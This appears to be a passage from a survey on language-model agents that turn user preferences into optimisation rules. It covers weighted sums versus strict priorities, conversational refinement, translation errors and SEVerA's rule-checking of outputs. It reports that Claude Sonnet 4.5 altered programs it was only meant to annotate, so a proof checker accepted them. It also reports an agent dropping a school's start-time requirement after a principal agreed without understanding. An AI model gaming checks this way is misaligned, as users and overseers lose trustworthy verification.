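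*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for a model to choose from a long list of flights, headphones or exam timetables. In LISTEN-U, the model reads the user's wishes and writes a weight for each feature. A program finds the option with the highest weighted sum, then the model looks at that option and adjusts the weights. In LISTEN-T, the model picks a favourite from each of several random batches and then chooses among the favourites, without a formula.

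LISTEN-U did very well when a weighted sum could represent the user's preferences, but less well otherwise. The headphones request originally included a strict budget and some required features. When the researchers removed these, LISTEN-U made much better choices, while LISTEN-T did about equally well with or without them.

To measure how well weighted sums fit a request, they generated 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the highest-scoring headphones were among those a person had ranked as the best matches. This happened 5.5% of the time with the hard limits and 24.4% without them. For the request with hard limits, the person had ranked 15 of the 77 products, so a random pick would be on the list 19.5% of the time. The random weighted sums did worse than that, probably because they favour products that are extreme in some way, such as very expensive ones.

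The hotel request could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model rescales walking time and rating from 0 to 1 across the six hotels, then weights walking time at 0.7 and rating at 0.3 because walking time matters most. If the program has no price filter, it books B for both landings. With both filters, it books D for the early landing but F for the late one. A user might well approve these weights because they look like a reasonable translation of "matters most".

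Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, reports a similar mistake in a system for the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. ParetoChat translates requests into settings for the software that assigns orders to couriers, which accepts either weights or a strict order of priorities. In a test on past data with 449 orders and 284 couriers, a user wanted the smallest possible delivery delay:

| Request | Translation | Delivery delay |
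|---|---|---|
| Minimise delivery delay | weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 288 minutes |
| Minimise it further, and what is the minimum? | the same weights | 288 minutes |
| The same request again | weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 | 285 minutes |
| Minimise it with the lexicographic method | strict priority | 285 minutes |

The user got a strict priority only by naming the method. In this case the strict priority didn't reduce the delay any further, but the user couldn't have known that in advance. The plan was slightly worse, with ten minutes of pickup delay instead of four and no improvement elsewhere, because the software doesn't guarantee an optimal solution. A correct translation therefore isn't enough if the solver searches badly.

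In the two sessions Ceyhan describes, the user asked ParetoChat seven times to minimise one measure without naming a method. ParetoChat used a strict priority three times and a weighted sum four times. Seven requests are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that ParetoChat can translate almost the same wording in different ways.

### Correcting the translation in conversation

ParetoChat shows the weights or priorities it has used, so the user can correct them. This helps only if the user understands them, and most travellers have never heard of lexicographic optimisation. A hotel agent could instead write, "I'll always choose the shorter walk, even if the other hotel has a much better rating," which the traveller can easily confirm or correct.

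Ceyhan also tested ParetoChat with a language model playing the user and a hidden formula scoring each solution. The simulated user looked at five to seven solutions on average, compared with 9 to 25 for two established methods, but often ended up with a worse one than those methods produced. Longer conversations improved the results. On problems with three objectives and a linear formula, ParetoChat found the best solution in one of 30 runs, but in nine of 30 when Ceyhan instructed the simulated user to keep going for at least 15 rounds.

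Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, measured the value of conversation more directly. Their agent helps people choose among three possible start times for each of ten San Francisco schools. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and 436 parents, principals and other users. Each user had a hidden score that rewarded a convenient time for one school, an even spread of students across the start times, and few changes to the current schedule.

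The agent found a schedule with the highest possible score in 65.1% of conversations but only 16.7% of single exchanges. Even when the researchers told users to say everything important at the start, single exchanges succeeded only 26.3% of the time. Conversations did better partly because they allowed more attempts, since the researchers counted the best schedule from each conversation and a tool told the user when a schedule was optimal. Users also mentioned some preferences only after seeing a schedule that violated those preferences. For example, a user might ask for a later start and mention crowding only when too many schools end up with the same start time.

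The researchers also compared agents that wrote their own code with one that could change the problem only through four predefined functions. These functions fix or forbid a school's start time, change an objective's weight, set a limit on an objective, or remove an earlier change.

| Agent | Conversations that found a best schedule |
|---|---|
| Own code, no description of the problem | 31.4% |
| Own code, with a description | 50.2% |
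| Own code, with a description and readable results | 54.8% |
| Fixed functions, with a description and readable results | 65.1% |

In one conversation, an agent that wrote its own code suggested testing a schedule in which some schools had no start time. A middle school principal agreed, probably without realising what this meant, and the agent removed the requirement that one preschool have a start time. The fixed functions used by the other agent don't allow this. When the same principal asked that agent for a 9:30 start and less disruption, it replied that the average change couldn't go below 16 minutes and offered three alternatives.

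With GPT-5, the first agent in the table improved to 44.7% while the last stayed about the same at 63.3%, so fixed functions may matter less as models get better. The four functions also can't express some requests, such as "if this school starts at 9:30, the one next door must too", so the agent would have to keep track of that condition itself.

### What a solver can't know

A solver applies exactly the rules and data it receives, so the remaining errors come from mistakes in translating the user's instructions into rules, from missing data, and from preferences the user didn't state.

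Few studies measure translation errors. Lee and colleagues compared 36 of their system's translations with their own versions. The 83% accuracy they report is the average similarity of the text, not the share of correct translations. Thirteen translations had a wrong name for an event or object, four added unnecessary detail to a name, and four more left out a logical connection. For example, the translation of "at least one snack must be given to the cook during the cooking process" left out "during the cooking process", so a snack given at any time would satisfy it.

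About one in nine rules therefore lost part of its logic. The wrong names can also hide violations, because the checker won't find a forbidden event if the rule uses a name that never appears in the plan. GPT-4 also made three errors when it converted 55 steps of three plans. The model that translated the rules has only 7 billion parameters, and both models are several years old, so current ones probably do better.

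Even a word-for-word translation into code can be wrong. If the traveller's flight lands at 00:30, the hotel program compares 00:30 with 22:00, treats the landing as early and books D, which has no night desk. A person would know that half past midnight counts as late. A developer who foresees the problem can prevent it by storing the date with the time.

Missing data leads to similar mistakes. Suppose E's page doesn't mention its night desk. A program that treats missing information as "no" will book F for the late landing and make the traveller walk two extra minutes. Treating it as "yes" could mean booking a hotel that is locked when the traveller arrives. Prices may also be incomplete. If the site leaves out a city tax of $12 a night, D really costs $210, and the program will book it even though it breaks the limit.

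*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unstated requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add notes to short computer programs so that a proof checker could confirm that they worked correctly. In 8.1% of cases, it changed the program itself. The checker accepted some of these answers because it had no rule that the program must stay the same. When the researchers made this an explicit rule in their own system, no answer broke it.

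### Blocking outputs that break a rule

SEVerA builds agents that use a language model's output only if it satisfies such rules. A program checks each output. If the output breaks a rule, the system gives the model feedback on which part it broke, and the model can try again, up to five attempts in total. If every attempt fails, the agent uses a simple fallback output that a verifier has already proved acceptable.

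Banerjee and colleagues tested this on the shop and airline tasks from the τ-bench family, using Qwen3-8B:

| System | Shop tasks completed | Shop rules broken | Airline tasks completed | Airline rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 11.3% | 76.3% | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| SEVerA without the rules | 49.4% | 10.3% | 44.7% | 25.5% |
| SEVerA | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% | 0% |

The zeros are what we'd expect, because the system never lets an output through if it breaks one of the formal rules. It is more informative that the agents completed at least as many tasks with the rules as without them. The airline improvement is only about three tasks, since there were 38 in the test. The agents still failed almost half the tasks, so keeping to the rules was far from enough to help the customer. (SEVerA's rules don't cover spending on tokens or calls, which INTENT's planner checks before each call.)

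The fallback produced the final output in 15.6% of the shop cases and 21.6% of the airline cases, compared with 2.1% to 7.9% for the maths and programming tasks. A system that always used the fallback completed only about 5% of the customer-service tasks, so customers probably didn't get what they wanted in most of the cases where SEVerA used the fallback.

Every attempt in these cases had broken a formal rule, so they aren't necessarily false blocks. A false block happens when the formal rule is stricter than the real one, or when the data is wrong. Banerjee and colleagues don't measure these separately.

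How much a false block matters depends on what happens after the agent is stopped. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings and 20 of them would break a limit. A check catches all 20 but also stops 5% of the other 980, which is 49 false blocks. If each broken limit costs the user $190, as it did when the traveller's employer refused to pay, the check prevents $3,800 in losses. If each false block only leads to a question that takes $2 of the user's time, the total cost is $98. But if nobody is there to answer and each false block leaves a traveller without a room, at a cost of $300, the total is $14,700 and the check does more harm than good.

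An agent can avoid most of that harm by trying the next acceptable option before giving up. If a wrong price causes the check to block D in the early-landing case, the agent can book A, which is just as close and rated 0.8 points lower.
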